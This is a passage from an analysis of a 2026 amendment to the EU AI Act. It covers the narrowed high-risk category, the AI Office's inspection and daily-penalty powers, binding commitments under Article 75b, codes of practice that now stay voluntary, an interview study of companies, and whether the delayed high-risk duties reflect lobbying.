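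The amendment also narrows the high-risk category. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if, among other conditions, it is a safety component or the product itself. The amendment makes clear that software used solely for comfort, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where a sectoral law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the overlapping duties can lapse. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized now get some of the relief that smaller ones get, including lower maximum fines for most breaches.

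None of these changes follows from the lack of standards. Recital 8, on literacy, refers to "experience shared by stakeholders" and to data on the burden for small companies. Removing duplicate paperwork may well be sensible, but the recitals' justification comes largely from the companies that have to do the paperwork.

### Powers that became stricter

The amendment also added the ban on nudification systems and gave the AI Office much stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model. Officials may now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive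 but may not review whether the inspection is needed.

The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that would be up to almost €14 million a day. Such a penalty makes it expensive to haggle over a request for information. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this kind of haggling as the problem with penalties that do not rise over time.

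Article 75b gives the AI Office a milder alternative. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding by decision and close the case. The Office must reject commitments that would not ensure compliance. It can reopen the case if the facts change, if the company breaks its commitments or if the company supplied misleading information. The Commission already had a similar power over providers of general-purpose models, and Article 75b adds one for AI systems.

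Suppose the Office suspects that an image generator's marks disappear too easily. The provider offers to add a second watermark by March and to publish test results every quarter, and the Office accepts. If the provider misses the March date, the Office can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the commitment, without first proving that the original marks were illegal. Breaking the same promise in a code of practice would not by itself allow a fine.

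A binding commitment saves the Office the time and risk of a full case. The company avoids a fine and a formal finding that it broke the law, and it helps write its own remedy. This negotiation creates some risk of regulatory capture, especially since Article 75b gives competitors and civil society groups no right to comment on an offer. As a safeguard, the Office must publish its decision, including the company's name and the main content. As of early December 2026, the Office does not seem to have accepted any commitments under this article.

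### Why a successful code now stays voluntary

As enacted in 2024, the AI Act let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The amendment removed this power for the codes on marking AI-generated content (Article 50(7)) and on general-purpose models (Article 56(6)). According to recital 41, such approval is not "strictly necessary" because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Commission now publishes its own assessment of whether a code is adequate, after considering the AI Board's opinion.

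The recital's argument is partly circular, because general validity might itself have given a code more legal effect. But nobody knew how much more, and the Commission does not appear to have granted it to either code. The change gives certainty to companies that prefer their own method of compliance, but it removes the possibility that signatories' competitors who refused to sign would one day have to follow the same text.

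The Commission can still write binding common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. Article 50(7) gives it this power for the marking code, and the existing Article 56(9) does so for the code on general-purpose models. Oddly, this means that a code that works stays voluntary. Suppose that by 2028 nearly every large provider uses the marking code's two layers of marks, and the method works well. Under the old text, the Commission might have extended the code to the few providers that still refused. Now it would first have to find the code inadequate, despite its success.

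That gives less reason to expect voluntary rules to become binding once they have been shown to work. Other routes remain, but none is as direct. A standards body can turn a code's content into a harmonised standard, but that too is voluntary, and JTC 21's record suggests that it could take years. Parliament and the Council can write a measure into the Act. If a provider under investigation commits to following a code, the AI Office can accept that commitment, but it would bind only that provider.

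The threat behind the codes is now weaker. Companies still have a reason to keep a code good enough to pass the Commission's regular reviews, because an inadequate one could lead to rules they like less. But they no longer have to fear that a demanding code will become compulsory for everyone. Being able to withdraw later might make them more willing to accept ambitious measures, but it might equally make those measures worth less.

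### What companies told researchers

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) examines how organisations were coping with the Act shortly before the Commission proposed to change it. The researchers conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants in October. The participants came from small and large companies in fields such as banking, health care and car manufacturing, and from civil society organisations. Two researchers grouped remarks from the transcripts into broader themes without starting from a fixed theory.

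Companies generally supported the Act's aims and its risk levels but had trouble applying it. They were unsure whether their products were high-risk, who was responsible when one company modified another's model, and whom to ask. The themes include an "atmosphere of uncertainty and fear", overlapping documentation, sceptical investors and companies that avoided high-risk products. Some remarks concerned "calculated non-compliance", and others concerned compliance as a competitive advantage. Civil society organisations defended the Act and warned against using simplification to weaken it. Both groups wanted timely guidance and harmonised standards.

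The study documents real difficulties but cannot show how common they are, because the researchers chose participants for variety rather than at random. The German AI Association, on whose board Kilian sits, supported the work and opened its networks to the researchers, so they probably reached companies with an interest in changing the Act. However, the interviews took place before the proposal appeared, so participants were not simply defending or attacking its text. Hacker and colleagues recommend adjusting the enforcement deadlines, among other short-term changes.

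### An adjustment or a win for lobbyists

The strong point in the case for the delay as a sensible adjustment is that no harmonised standard for high-risk systems had legal effect on the original starting date. The JRC had described the slow progress two years earlier, and many national authorities were not ready either. Large companies could have paid lawyers to interpret the duties, but small ones would have had to guess, and 27 countries might have judged their guesses differently. Even the civil society groups in the interview study wanted standards to arrive in time. Supporters of adaptable law recommend this kind of change when a timetable's assumptions have failed.

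But the lack of standards did not by itself force this delay. When standards are missing or inadequate, the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It preferred to wait for a text that reflected agreement among industry and other groups. Waiting may well produce better rules, but people affected by high-risk systems will have to wait longer for the protections in the high-risk rules.

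The suspicion of lobbying arises partly because companies that gain from a later start have employees on the committee whose lateness justified it. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suggested that large technology companies had deliberately slowed the European work to keep decisions in international bodies where the companies have more influence. The group published no document that proves this. A sincere preference among companies for a single global standard would also explain the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001.

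The amendment also loosened duties that had nothing to do with standards, and its recitals cite consultations with stakeholders to justify this. That is better evidence of industry's influence. The Commission's proposal would have loosened the rules further, but Parliament and the Council restored part of the literacy and registration duties and added the new ban, which is hard to reconcile with the view that industry controlled the outcome. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, anyone alleging it would still have to show that companies' actions caused the delay and that the delay harmed the public.

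Both explanations could be true. If companies helped to slow the committee, the postponement was a reasonable response to a problem that some of the companies it benefited had helped cause. The next deadline will be a better test, because lawmakers now know how slowly the committee works and the Commission has time to prepare common specifications. If the standards are late again in 2027 and lawmakers postpone the duties a second time, companies will have good reason to conclude that a slow committee protects them from regulation.
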